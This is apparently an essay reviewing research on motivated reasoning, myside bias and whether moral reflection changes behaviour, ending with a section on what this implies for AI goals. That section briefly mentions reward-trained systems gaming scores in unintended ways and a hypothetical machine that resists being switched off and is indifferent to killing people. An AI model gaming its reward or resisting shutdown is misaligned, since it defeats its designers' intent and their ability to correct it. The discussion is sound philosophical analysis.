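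- with the cream: 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 223 ÷ 298, or about 75 percent
- without the cream: 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 107 ÷ 128, or about 84 percent

People who used the cream were therefore more likely to get worse than people who didn't. Kahan and colleagues had chosen the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about cities. The rows were for cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the columns were for cities where crime had gone down or up. When the table showed that crime had fallen in 223 cities with a ban, the ban looked like a success at first glance. But crime fell in only 75 percent of the cities with a ban, compared with 84 percent of those without one. For some participants the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer. The correct answer therefore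 suited conservative Republicans in the first version and liberal Democrats in the second, while neither group had a political reason to care about the cream.

The researchers also measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, using nine short problems. The average participant solved 3.7 of them.

The table was hard to read, and 59 percent of participants got it wrong. In the skin cream versions, more numerate people did better whatever their politics, although the share who found the right answer reached three-quarters only among roughly the top tenth. In the gun versions, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited people's politics. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who had solved seven of the numeracy problems with people who had solved three. When the right answer suited their politics, the more numerate were 21 percentage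 points more likely to find it if they were conservative and 32 points more likely if they were liberal. When it did not, their advantage was only 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, too small to distinguish from no advantage.

As a result, the gap between people who welcomed the correct answer and people who didn't was 25 points among the less numerate and 45 among the more numerate. This 20-point difference is the effect the researchers called motivated numeracy. Its margin of error was 16 points, so the true difference could have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

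Kahan and colleagues attributed the result to when people stop thinking. A person accepts the answer a shortcut gives her if she likes it. If she doesn't, she looks harder at the table and, if she is numerate, finds the right comparison. Ditto and Lopez's students did something similar when they checked bad news more than good news. Kahan and colleagues added that this can be sensible for the individual. One person's opinion about handguns has practically no effect on crime, but she could lose her friends' trust by holding an opinion they reject. If so, clever people are using their ability to serve the goal of belonging to a group, even when this makes them less accurate.

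The philosophical paper *Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy* (2024) objects that this explanation contains motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning, because a numerate person who dislikes the first answer reasons well and gets the right result. But she would have stopped at the wrong answer if she had liked it. Ruth stopped reading after one reassuring report, and it would be odd to say that her wish didn't bias her reasoning just because she understood that report perfectly.

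More numerate people were no worse than less numerate people at reading unwelcome data, and they were better at reading welcome data. As a result, the two political sides ended up further apart, even though numeracy made neither side less accurate.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people were biased toward welcome conclusions, but did not find that numerate people were more biased. A guest post on the site of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), disputed whether the study was a convincing replication.

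More failed replications followed. Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication with 3,000 participants. It found no general tendency for political bias to vary with numeracy, according to *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024), but *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) classifies its results as mixed. By the latter paper's count of earlier work, one independent team had reproduced the effect (in Australia), six studies had failed to, and three had found mixed results.

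A count like this is crude because it gives a small study as much weight as a large one. A meta-analysis of the pooled original data would be more informative. Kahan and his colleagues had also argued that replications might be failing because they used small samples of whoever was available, rather than samples that represented the American public.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet that objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after one of the original researchers had confirmed it was suitable. They used the same numbers in the table but assigned each participant to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

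Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped them almost equally in both cases, with an estimated benefit of 0.111 for welcome answers and 0.110 for unwelcome ones, on the same scale. This closely matches the pattern expected if ability leaves bias unchanged.

On gun control, the topic of the original study, the results pointed in the opposite direction. Less numerate people did about 19 points better when the correct answer was welcome, while more numerate people did only about 2 points better. This suggests that ability reduces bias, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only about 470 people can have seen each topic, fewer than saw the gun tables in the original experiment. The study is therefore strong evidence against a large effect across political topics, but weaker evidence about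 guns.

To examine how people reach their answers, McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, gave 2,799 people data about gun control across three studies. In the first two, participants were right more often when they liked the correct answer, and neither their numeracy nor their effort made a difference to this bias. Participants who reached a correct answer they liked often did so for a bad reason. Training in statistics did not reduce the bias.

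This is a problem for Kahan's explanation. If numerate people find the right comparison by working harder on unwelcome first impressions, they should be able to give that comparison as their reason. McKenna and Dunning found instead that people used whatever convenient reason led to the conclusion they preferred. Someone can do that without being good at mathematics, which would explain why people who are better at it are not more biased.

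Bias does not appear on every topic. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* found no sign that Americans read numerical data about Covid-19 in a way that suited their party. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, participants did favour data that fitted their attitudes. More numerate participants judged two fictitious studies more evenly, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how much people favoured their own side.

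Kahan's effect may exist in some settings, since one independent team found it. But it mostly fails to replicate, so it is weak evidence that intelligence generally makes people more partisan. Political bias itself has replicated much better.

### Different judgments without different wishes

Even if better reasoners did disagree more about the same evidence, that would not show that they were reasoning toward what they wanted. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) objected in *Bayesian or biased?* that experiments on this question tend to measure people's political identities but neglect their more specific prior beliefs. They also objected that the experiments tend not to compare people's conclusions with those an unbiased person would have reached.

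A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for a claim and changes it according to how well the claim predicts the evidence. She has no wishes about the answer. But two Bayesians who start with different probabilities can reasonably judge the same study differently.

For example, Ann thinks there is an 80 percent chance that gun bans reduce crime, and Ben thinks the chance is 20 percent. Both read a study that concludes bans reduce crime. Neither can tell whether the study is sound, and both initially put the chance that it is at 50 percent. A sound study gets the right answer 90 percent of the time, while a flawed one is right only half the time.

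If the study is sound, Ann expects it to conclude that bans work with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it is flawed, she expects that conclusion with probability 0.5. Once she has read it, the chance that it is sound is

0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5) ≈ 60 percent.

Ben would expect a sound study to conclude that bans work with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. For him, the chance that it is sound is

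0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5) ≈ 34 percent.

Ann therefore trusts the study nearly twice as much as Ben does, although both followed the same rule and neither cares who is right.

Ability could also widen such a disagreement without any motive. Suppose two less skilled readers share Ann's and Ben's opinions but don't think to ask whether the result is plausible. Both would leave the chance that the study is sound at 50 percent, so they would agree about it. Ann and Ben would be 26 points apart, but they would be using their knowledge better.

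To detect bias, a researcher therefore has to measure what people believed beforehand and how much they changed their beliefs in response to the evidence. Ann should go from 80 to about 90 percent confidence that bans work, and Ben from 20 to about 37. Ben would be biased if his confidence hardly changed, or if he became more confident that bans fail. In two such studies, Tappin and colleagues gave people imperfect but informative signals about political questions and compared their new beliefs with those calculated using the Bayesian rule. People who did better on puzzles with tempting wrong answers ended up closer to the calculated beliefs, and there was little evidence that they deviated more in favour of their own party.

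The objection applies less directly to Kahan's table. His participants had to say what the numbers showed, not whether the study was trustworthy, and 75 percent is less than 84 percent regardless of their views on guns. But prior beliefs could still affect how carefully a person checks the numbers, just as Ditto and Lopez's students had reason to recheck a result that surprised them.

One of Kahan's own results suggests that expectations did matter. With politics and numeracy held at their averages, participants were 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban was followed by more crime than when it showed that the ban was followed by less. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggested that many people, whatever their politics, expected the ban not to work.

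Yu and Opfer tested expectations by asking 1,000 Americans what they thought about the topic before showing them the data. They found no motivated numeracy when they classified people by politics, but when they classified people by their earlier opinions, numeracy helped more with answers that agreed with those opinions. The same happened with the skin cream, which has no political side. This fits the idea that numerate people rely more on what they already believe, but the analysis was unplanned, and on two of the four versions of the task, more numerate people oddly did worse than less numerate people, even without taking opinions into account.

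Stagnaro and colleagues used a better sample and found no such link between numeracy and prior beliefs. They also found that, after accounting for prior beliefs, people did about 8 points better when the answer was politically welcome. So prior beliefs probably don't explain all of the political bias, although a short survey question only roughly measures everything a person has heard about taxes or the police.

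Prior beliefs can result from earlier wishes. If Ruth has spent a year avoiding her father's doctor, she may now sincerely expect her father to be well, and she may reasonably doubt a neighbour who says otherwise. Someone who examined only her reaction to the neighbour would find nothing wrong.

### Intelligence and one-sided arguments

Perkins, Farady and Bushey (1991) studied how people of different intelligence construct arguments, which leaves more room for invention than reading a table and is closer to what Ruth does when she weighs the job. They asked participants for a first opinion on public questions, such as whether giving schools more money would improve teaching and learning. Participants then listed all the relevant reasons they could think of, on either side, and the researchers counted how many supported each participant's own opinion and how many opposed it.

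Perkins and his colleagues found that people with higher IQs gave more reasons for their own side but no more for the other side. They concluded that people "invest their IQ in buttressing their own case".

The researchers measured how many reasons people listed, not whether they judged those reasons fairly, so this result doesn't establish that ability amplifies bias. A cleverer participant who lists six reasons may know that four of them are weak. She may also have considered the other side before forming her opinion and seen no need to write it down. When the researchers pressed people for reasons against their own view, they could come up with many more, so they had an ability to see the other side that they had not used. Mercier and Sperber would expect people to leave finding those reasons to an opponent.

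Later work mostly found that intelligence makes little difference to how biased people are. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed research on how people generate arguments, evaluate evidence and test hypotheses. Across these tasks, people's myside bias had very little to do with their intelligence. This is unusual, because more intelligent people do somewhat better on many other tests of reasoning errors.

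In one experiment, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of the other car in a crash. About 78 percent thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistic about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only about 51 percent thought Germany should ban it. The gap was as large among students with higher college entrance test scores as among those with lower scores. Some of this gap could be reasonable, since people may feel more entitled to demand safety on their own country's roads than to tell another country what to do. But that would not explain why the gap was no different among more intelligent students.

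University students vary less in intelligence than the public does, so studies of them could miss a real but modest link between intelligence and bias. Stagnaro and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling from the whole adult population, and they too found that more able people were neither more nor less biased. The two kinds of research have different weaknesses, so their agreement adds some support to this finding.

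Education may reduce myside bias more than intelligence does. Toplak and Stanovich (2003) asked students to give arguments on three issues and found less myside bias among those who had spent more years at university, after allowing for age and cognitive ability. But Perkins had found that students near the end of high school, college or graduate school argued scarcely better than students who had just started at the same level. Since these studies compared different people instead of following the same ones, the more biased students may also have been the ones who left. In Toplak and Stanovich's study, a student who was very one-sided about one issue was not especially likely to be one-sided about the others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that some people are biased reasoners in general. One-sidedness may depend more on what a person believes about the particular issue and how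 much she cares about it.

If so, an observer trying to predict whether Ruth will deceive herself about her father would learn almost nothing from her intelligence and more from how badly she wants the job.

### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Professional philosophers have spent years learning to test moral arguments for consistency, so if training in reasoning protects anyone's values from irrelevant influences, it should protect theirs. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) by changing the order in which people read moral dilemmas.

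Almost every philosopher knows two of the dilemmas. In both, a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone acts. In one, a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Most people think pushing is worse. But people who read about pushing first tend to judge the switch more harshly than they otherwise would, so they are more likely to rate the two actions as equally bad.

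The order in which someone reads the stories has nothing to do with whether either action is right, yet it affected the judgments of more than 300 professional philosophers about as much as those of other academics and people outside universities. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. A philosopher who has just rated pushing and switching as equally bad has less need for a principle that distinguishes them.

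In a second study (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case. This did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on these questions, or that they already held a stable opinion about them, were as susceptible as the rest.

These studies test the effect of specialized training, and only on a few puzzles about which even experts may be unsure. A philosopher who wavers over runaway vehicles could still have quite steady views about cruelty. The studies don't measure intelligence, since the other academics were presumably clever too. The effects also aren't motivated reasoning, because nobody has a stake in the order of two stories.

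But the experiments, unlike the work on political bias, had participants think about values as well as facts. Müller and Cannon argue that an intelligent agent could reflect on its goals and revise them. The philosophers may have been doing something like this when they moved from particular cases to a principle, so their principles were evidently open to change. The direction of the change depended on which story they had read first. The tendency reading claims that people's values move in a particular direction as they become better at reasoning. If expert reflection often works the way it did in these experiments, people could revise their values a great deal without any such movement.

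## Does moral reflection change what people do?

Philosophers can revise their principles and still live as before. Müller and Cannon counted this failure to act on a revision among the ways an intelligent agent could keep its goals. Professors of ethics are an obvious group to check, because thinking about right and wrong is their job.

### Ethicists and their colleagues

In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) set out several simple views of what philosophical reflection does. Each view leads to a prediction about ethicists, assuming they reflect more than other professors but are otherwise similar.

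| What reflection does | Ethicists' conduct | Match between their views and conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals moral truths that people then act on | Better | Closer |
| Changes neither views nor conduct | Same | Same |
| Supplies excuses for what people do anyway | Same | Closer |
| Supplies excuses that free people to behave worse | Worse | Closer |
| Reveals moral truths that people don't act on | Same | Perhaps looser |

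In 2009 Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed professors in five American states. They received replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields, 58 percent of those they contacted. The survey asked how good or bad various acts were, and later about the respondents' own behaviour. The subjects included voting, eating meat, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, and staying in touch with one's mother.

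Ethicists reported mostly the same behaviour as other professors. For example, 68 percent of ethicists said their driving licence marked them as organ donors, compared with 65 percent of other philosophers and 69 percent of professors outside philosophy.

People tend to flatter themselves in surveys, so Schwitzgebel and Rust compared some answers with records. Almost everyone who claimed to have voted in the 2008 presidential election had done so. Claims about email were less reliable. The researchers had sent the professors up to three messages that seemed to come from students. Of the 122 professors who received all three and said they answered every student email, only 31 percent had replied to all three. Some of them may not have counted a stranger as one of their students. Ethicists' answers were about as accurate as other philosophers'. According to the records, ethicists also voted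 about as often as other professors and answered about as many of the messages.

In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) combined 17 measures from this survey and other studies, including whether people at philosophy conferences talked during presentations or left their cups behind. Ethicists broke the assumed norm in 20.8 percent of observations, and other philosophers in 21.1 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 against them.

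This is a narrow range, but some of the data are only a rough guide to how ethicists behave. Some measures covered people who attended ethics talks or failed to return ethics books to the library, and not all of those people are ethicists. Many of the measures also concern small matters, and a philosopher's views on justice may have no bearing on what she does with a coffee cup.

Ethicists' views predicted their conduct about as well as other professors' views predicted theirs. The average correlation was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for professors outside philosophy, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Apart from ethicists' stricter opinions on some subjects, these findings fit the view that reflection changes nothing.

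### What ethicists say about meat and what they eat

The largest difference of opinion was about regularly eating the meat of mammals. Sixty percent of ethicists rated this as morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors in other fields. Yet 37 percent of ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of other philosophers and 45 percent of the other professors. The differences in what the groups said they had eaten were not statistically significant.

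Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey cannot show whether ethicists ignore their own views on eating meat or act on them about as much as other people would. Ethicists who rated eating meat as bad were much less likely to have eaten it at the dinner the survey asked about (27 percent) than ethicists who did not (52 percent). If the belief makes anyone 25 points less likely to eat meat at dinner, ethicists should have been about 10 points less likely to have eaten it than professors outside philosophy, because they were 41 points more likely to hold the belief (0.41 × 25). They were in fact 8 points less likely, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, a range that includes both 10 and zero.

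Ethicists held the belief more often than other philosophers but ate slightly more meat, though the difference in meat-eating is also well within the margin of error. But 27 percent of ethicists said they ate no mammal meat, compared with 20 percent of other philosophers and 13 percent of the rest.

Diet could also influence belief. Someone who gave up meat for her health may later decide that eating it is wrong. Respondents probably also understated how much meat they ate. Among those who reported one meat meal a week, 21 percent had eaten meat the previous evening. Even if they ate it only in the evening, that figure should have been about 14 percent, or one in seven.

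Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* quotes their conclusion that ethicists had stronger moral views but "did not differ in their moral behavior or attitude-behavior consistency". This independent replication is valuable because Schwitzgebel and Rust had led all the earlier quantitative studies. One result differed, in that German-speaking ethicists were more likely than their colleagues to be vegetarian. FORRT's online atlas entry *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* classifies the replication as mixed.

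Comparing professions is a weak test of whether reflection changes behavior. People may take up ethics because they are unusually troubled by their own conduct, in which case reflection might have improved them only to average. Professors may have already made any changes philosophy would prompt while they were students. They may also eat what their colleagues eat, regardless of their own views. A better test would give some people a reason to reflect on a question and compare them with people who had not reflected on it.

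### A class on meat and a class on charity

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports such a test with 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Cokelet and Singer, who had taught the ethics of eating meat, expected students to buy less meat afterwards. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change because of his earlier findings about ethicists.

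For one week, about half of the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest covered giving to charity. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article in which the philosopher James Rachels argued that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and could also watch an 11-minute video that included footage from farms. The charity groups had an article, a discussion and an optional video about charitable giving.

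In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43 percent of the meat groups agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity groups. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students, who did not know that anyone would examine them. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which excludes most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat groups and stayed at 52 percent in the charity groups.

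Meat purchases fell by about one-eighth. Many students seem to have cut down slightly, and only one appears to have become a vegetarian after the class. The reduction lasted at least several weeks and showed no sign of fading before the data ended.

A second measure showed no difference between the groups. Students received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and in each group about 10 percent of those who used them bought a meal without meat. But students used only a third of the vouchers, so this test could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points. The main result also has weaknesses. The researchers could not fully randomize who attended which class, and they had not registered their analysis of the receipts in advance. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups, and that if one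 day in class could change what students ate, another nudge might change it back.

### The follow-up

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tried again with 730 students and registered their main tests beforehand. This time every student attended a class on meat. About half of the groups began the class with the video, and the rest did not see it. For comparison, the researchers used the receipts of 226 students who were not taking the courses.

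The results for purchases of at least $4.99 in both experiments were as follows.

| | Share with meat before | Share with meat after |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, charity class | 52% | 52% |
| First experiment, meat class | 52% | 45% |
| Follow-up, no class | 52% | 53% |
| Follow-up, meat class with film | 51% | 37% |
| Follow-up, meat class without film | 50% | 47% |

In the film and non-film classes combined, the share fell from 51 to 42 percent. This supports the first result, but only 113 of the students who took the class had usable receipts, far fewer than the researchers had hoped.

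The pandemic prevented a longer follow-up. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study by Jalil and colleagues (2020) that tracked students for a whole academic year. Students in some economics classes at Occidental College spent about 55 minutes hearing how meat production affects the climate and how a vegetarian diet benefits health. The share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent, then slowly returned to roughly where it started. If the effect of the philosophy classes also faded over a year, those students changed a habit only temporarily.

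### Which part of the class mattered

After the first experiment, Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he thought social influence had mattered most, the video next and rational argument least. His co-authors thought reason might have played a larger part. The follow-up can test some of these explanations separately.

In the first experiment, all the teaching assistants for the meat classes were vegetarians, and students may have copied them or wanted their approval. In the follow-up, most of the assistants ate meat. Among students taught by meat-eaters, meat still fell from 28 to 23 percent of all purchases, including snacks. Among those taught by vegetarians, it fell from 30 to 23 percent. So the effect probably did not require a vegetarian teacher.

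Classmates may have mattered more. At the end of each class in the follow-up, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5 percent in one group to 79 percent in another. One assistant reported that a student stood up and announced a plan to pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

The evidence about emotion is harder to interpret. Students who saw the film were no more likely to condemn eating meat than those who did not, and slightly fewer pledged (36 against 41 percent). But their meat purchases fell much further. Among students who did not see the film, the fall in larger purchases was not statistically significant, though the fall in all purchases, from 30 to 25 percent, just was. The film may have affected what students ate more than what they thought, or the difference may be partly chance.

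In the first experiment, students' opinions about whether eating factory farmed meat is unethical were only weakly correlated with what they bought afterwards (−0.13). The link should have been stronger if the argument worked by convincing students, although gaps in the receipts would weaken any such link. The discussion may also have prompted some students who already disapproved of factory farming to act on that opinion.

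Even a student who responded only to Rachels's article may not have responded to its reasoning. The article describes how farms treat animals, and a reader who knew little about this beforehand could lose her appetite for ham without considering whether the argument was sound.

### Arguments for giving money away

The charity classes were less successful. Their students read an article in which Singer argued that it is unethical to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. Afterwards, they were no more likely than students in the meat classes to condemn such spending, and they were less inclined to say they would avoid it. On a scale from −3 to 3, they averaged −0.33, compared with 0.04 for the meat classes.

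Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students may have reacted against the argument. Others may have realized how much they would have to give up to follow it, since Singer's examples of luxury include spending $200 a month on restaurant meals. The experiment measured what these students thought and planned, but not what they gave.

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed two economics studies of giving to student charities and two laboratory studies of honesty. He found no sign of an overall effect from ethics teaching, but thought there was too little research to draw a conclusion.

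Ethicists' giving is also hard to interpret. Only 9 percent of ethicists thought that the typical professor had no duty to give to charity, compared with about a quarter of the other groups. Among those who gave anything, the typical ethicist reported giving 3.7 percent of their income, more than other philosophers (2.6 percent) but about the same as professors in other fields (3.6 percent). Ethicists did no better on the one direct test, in which Schwitzgebel and Rust promised half of the people they surveyed a $10 donation to charity for completing the questionnaire. The promise raised the response rate of other philosophers from 59 to 67 percent, but 59 percent of ethicists replied with or without it.

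One reason for the difference between the two topics may be the size of the sacrifice. A student who buys a cheese quesadilla instead of a burger still gets lunch, while someone who accepts Singer's argument about charity may have to give up a lot. The researchers also chose to study meat partly because teachers had said that students sometimes changed their diets after discussing it. The meat experiments therefore probably show what ethics teaching can do in a favourable case, and its usual effect may be smaller.

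### How to isolate the argument

To test whether reasons change conduct, researchers would have to hold everything else constant. They could give each student a text to read alone, with no film, teacher or discussion. Every text would contain the same facts about farms and the same story about one pig. One version would contain nothing else, a second would add Rachels's argument, and a third would add a poor argument for the same conclusion, such as that eating meat is wrong because people used to eat less of it. The researchers would then collect receipts for a year without telling the students in advance which purchases they meant to study.

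If the facts and the story account for the whole effect, all the students should cut down on meat equally. If students simply respond to being told that meat is wrong, a poor argument should work as well as Rachels's. If they weigh the reasons, his argument should reduce meat purchases more than a poor one does. Researchers could repeat the test with arguments in favour of eating meat, to see whether students also resist poor arguments for what they already want to do.

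Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 52 to 45 percent, the researchers would need about 800 independent purchases per group. If the argument accounted for only half of that fall, they would need about 3,200. In practice they would need more, because purchases by the same student tend to be alike. The follow-up recorded only 672 purchases of at least $4.99 in the classes that were not shown the film.

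### What a change in diet says about goals

After a class that asked them to reflect on Rachels's argument, many students bought less meat, even though they had no reason to think a researcher would notice. Students who enjoyed burgers could easily have avoided giving them up by finding fault with the argument. If reflection only supplied excuses, the class should have given them better excuses without changing what they bought. The sacrifice was small, but it went against their appetites. If the study described above showed that the argument was responsible, it would be good evidence that reflection can do more than rationalize.

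If moral reflection did change what people do, that would not show that anyone had acquired a new final goal. Rachels's argument against eating meat appeals to a dislike of suffering that his readers already have, and abolitionists may have made the same kind of appeal. A student could also accept his argument and still like burgers just as much.

Researchers could look for a change in goals by offering students meat that they believed had caused no suffering. A student who gladly ate it would still have her old appetite, and would have avoided meat only because of the harm to animals. To find out whether her concern for animals was new, the researchers would need to know what she had been willing to give up for them before the class. If she had refused even trivial sacrifices to spare animals pain she knew about, but made large ones for years after the class, it would be harder to say that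 the argument had only reminded her of something she already cared about.

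## What the human evidence shows about artificial intelligence

Experiments on people provide evidence about human beliefs, verdicts and conduct. To learn about machines from them, we have to infer something about human goals and then apply it to minds that did not evolve, and the evidence gets weaker at each step.

### From rationalization to the orthogonality thesis

The possibility reading, on which high intelligence can go with almost any goal, depends little on psychology. Studying more people could not establish it, because human goals cover only a small part of the range of possible goals.

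Machines are better evidence on this question than people are. Dung points out that engineers can train a system to maximize almost any reward very well, such as the score in a video game. Some of these systems very competently collect points in ways their designers never intended, such as by moving in circles indefinitely. If the reward determines what such a system ultimately pursues, then skill and goals can vary independently, at least in games. Dung leaves open whether this would hold for a system that could handle a wide range of real-world tasks. Perhaps engineers can train such broad abilities only with certain rewards, which would limit the goals such a system could have.

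The tendency reading needs evidence that gains in ability do not push goals in any particular direction. Studies of numeracy and intelligence mostly found that ability made little difference to how biased people were, but they measured how people handled evidence and arguments, not what people wanted. That leaves the more general fact that people rationalize a great deal, which is weaker evidence than it may seem.

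Suppose, with invented probabilities, that widespread rationalization has a probability of 0.95 if reflection only ever serves people's drives, and 0.8 if reflection sometimes revises them. The ratio of the two, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence favours the first view:

0.95 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.2

If someone thought the two views equally likely beforehand, this evidence should raise her probability for the first only slightly, from 50 percent to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.8), or about 54 percent.

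The second probability is high because people would often rationalize even if they could revise their goals. Ruth, the hospital administrator, may be able to give up her ambition, but on most days she has no reason to try. She still gains from looking good to her brother, and like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings, she may not know why she chose as she did.

More studies of the same kind would not help much. Ten studies showing that people rationalize would still establish only one fact, so it would be a mistake to multiply their ratios together and get about 5.6. A different kind of evidence could shift the odds more. Suppose researchers followed people for decades and found nobody who reflected on their goals and then made a lasting change that required sacrifice. If this result had a probability of 0.9 on the first view and 0.3 on the second, the ratio would be 3, and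 even odds would become a 75 percent probability for the first view.

The evidence also has to apply to machines. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that machines resemble people in this respect, and that if they don't, the human evidence is irrelevant and the probability stays at 50 percent. The 54 percent then falls to 0.6 × 0.543 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 53 percent. Other numbers would give other results, but rationalization can be strong evidence only if it would be surprising in a species that sometimes revises its goals.

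### Judging a new goal by the old one

Müller and Cannon cite human reflection against the orthogonality thesis, arguing that a machine with general intelligence could also think about its goals and change them. Häggström replies that an agent needs a standard for comparing goals. If a machine with the goal of making paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead, its goal has not changed yet, so it still compares the two by the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching will nearly always be a mistake.

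He allows for exceptions. In one example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker, along with every paperclip it comes across, unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. After reflection, the machine revises its final goal, but only because the change serves the old goal by leading to more paperclips.

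Müller and Cannon also asked why a machine that plays Go could realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but not that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answered that the machine could consider both ideas, but intelligence helps an agent reject false claims as well as accept true ones. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad unless it reduces the number of wins. If "bad" means something independent of the machine's goal, such as reducing the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world, the machine could agree that killing everyone is bad and still not care.

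Häggström suggests that people revise their goals because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any. They try different ways of life until one suits them, and other people can easily influence them. On this account, people's greater flexibility is not a sign of greater intelligence. He thinks one of the closest human parallels to the machine's single-mindedness is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose.

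Part of the argument is true by definition. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. No observed change of goal could then count against his view, and the same is true of the proposal to count only unchanging drives as final goals in humans.

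Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable goal of making paperclips is possible. That might be impossible if objective moral truths exist, every sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them is enough to make an agent act on them. He doubts this but does not rule it out. He adds that if an agent's goals change over time, they might settle almost anywhere, only on the one true morality, or on one of a limited number of stable goals. The last possibility is a middle position that came out of comments from Stuart Armstrong. In that case, the tendency reading could be false even though some of those stable goals might be terrible.

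If Häggström is right about people, Ruth is a poor model for an agent that knows what it wants. If she stops caring about status after thinking about it for a weekend, she may only have learned what she wanted all along, and an agent that already knew its goals would have nothing to learn. If she keeps her ambition by not examining it, that is weak evidence that a clear-sighted paperclip maker would keep its goal. The argument about standards, which doesn't depend on experiments on self-deception, is the better reason to expect the paperclip maker to keep its goal.

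### Drives that bias thought

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, argued that people run on "corrupted hardware", in that they evolved in some cases to think they are acting for the good of others when their behaviour benefits themselves. A revolutionary may sincerely believe himself morally better than the corrupt rulers he wants to replace, and then become corrupt once he has power. He need not have planned this, and may behave this way because ancestors who did so left more descendants.

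This resembles Trivers's theory, but Yudkowsky used it to advise people to be wary of breaking a moral rule for the greater good, because their sense that doing so would help others is unreliable. He thought this advice depended on how humans evolved. Philosophers ask whether it would be right to kill one innocent person if that would certainly save five. Yudkowsky replied that he could not put himself in that position, because only minds unlike human ones could have the certainty the question requires. An AI with no inbuilt tendency to be corrupted by power would not have his reason for distrusting its own conclusions.

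So on his account, the biases come from a particular evolutionary history, and studying them reveals little about how intelligence and goals relate in general. One objection is that humans could pass their biases on to the AI systems they build. This objection is more serious for systems that learn from human writing than for an imaginary machine whose designers wrote down its goal.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, proposed a mechanism for motivated reasoning that would not require people to have evolved to deceive anyone. In a 2023 series of essays, he argued that the brain constantly assigns a positive or negative value to a person's thoughts, and that these values ultimately derive from innate drives. Thoughts with a positive value tend to stay and develop, while those with a negative value tend to give way to others. This helps people choose plans, because they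 drop the ones that look bad, but it also affects which facts they think about. For example, the idea of ringing her father's doctor makes Ruth uneasy, so she turns to something else and never learns what the doctor knows.

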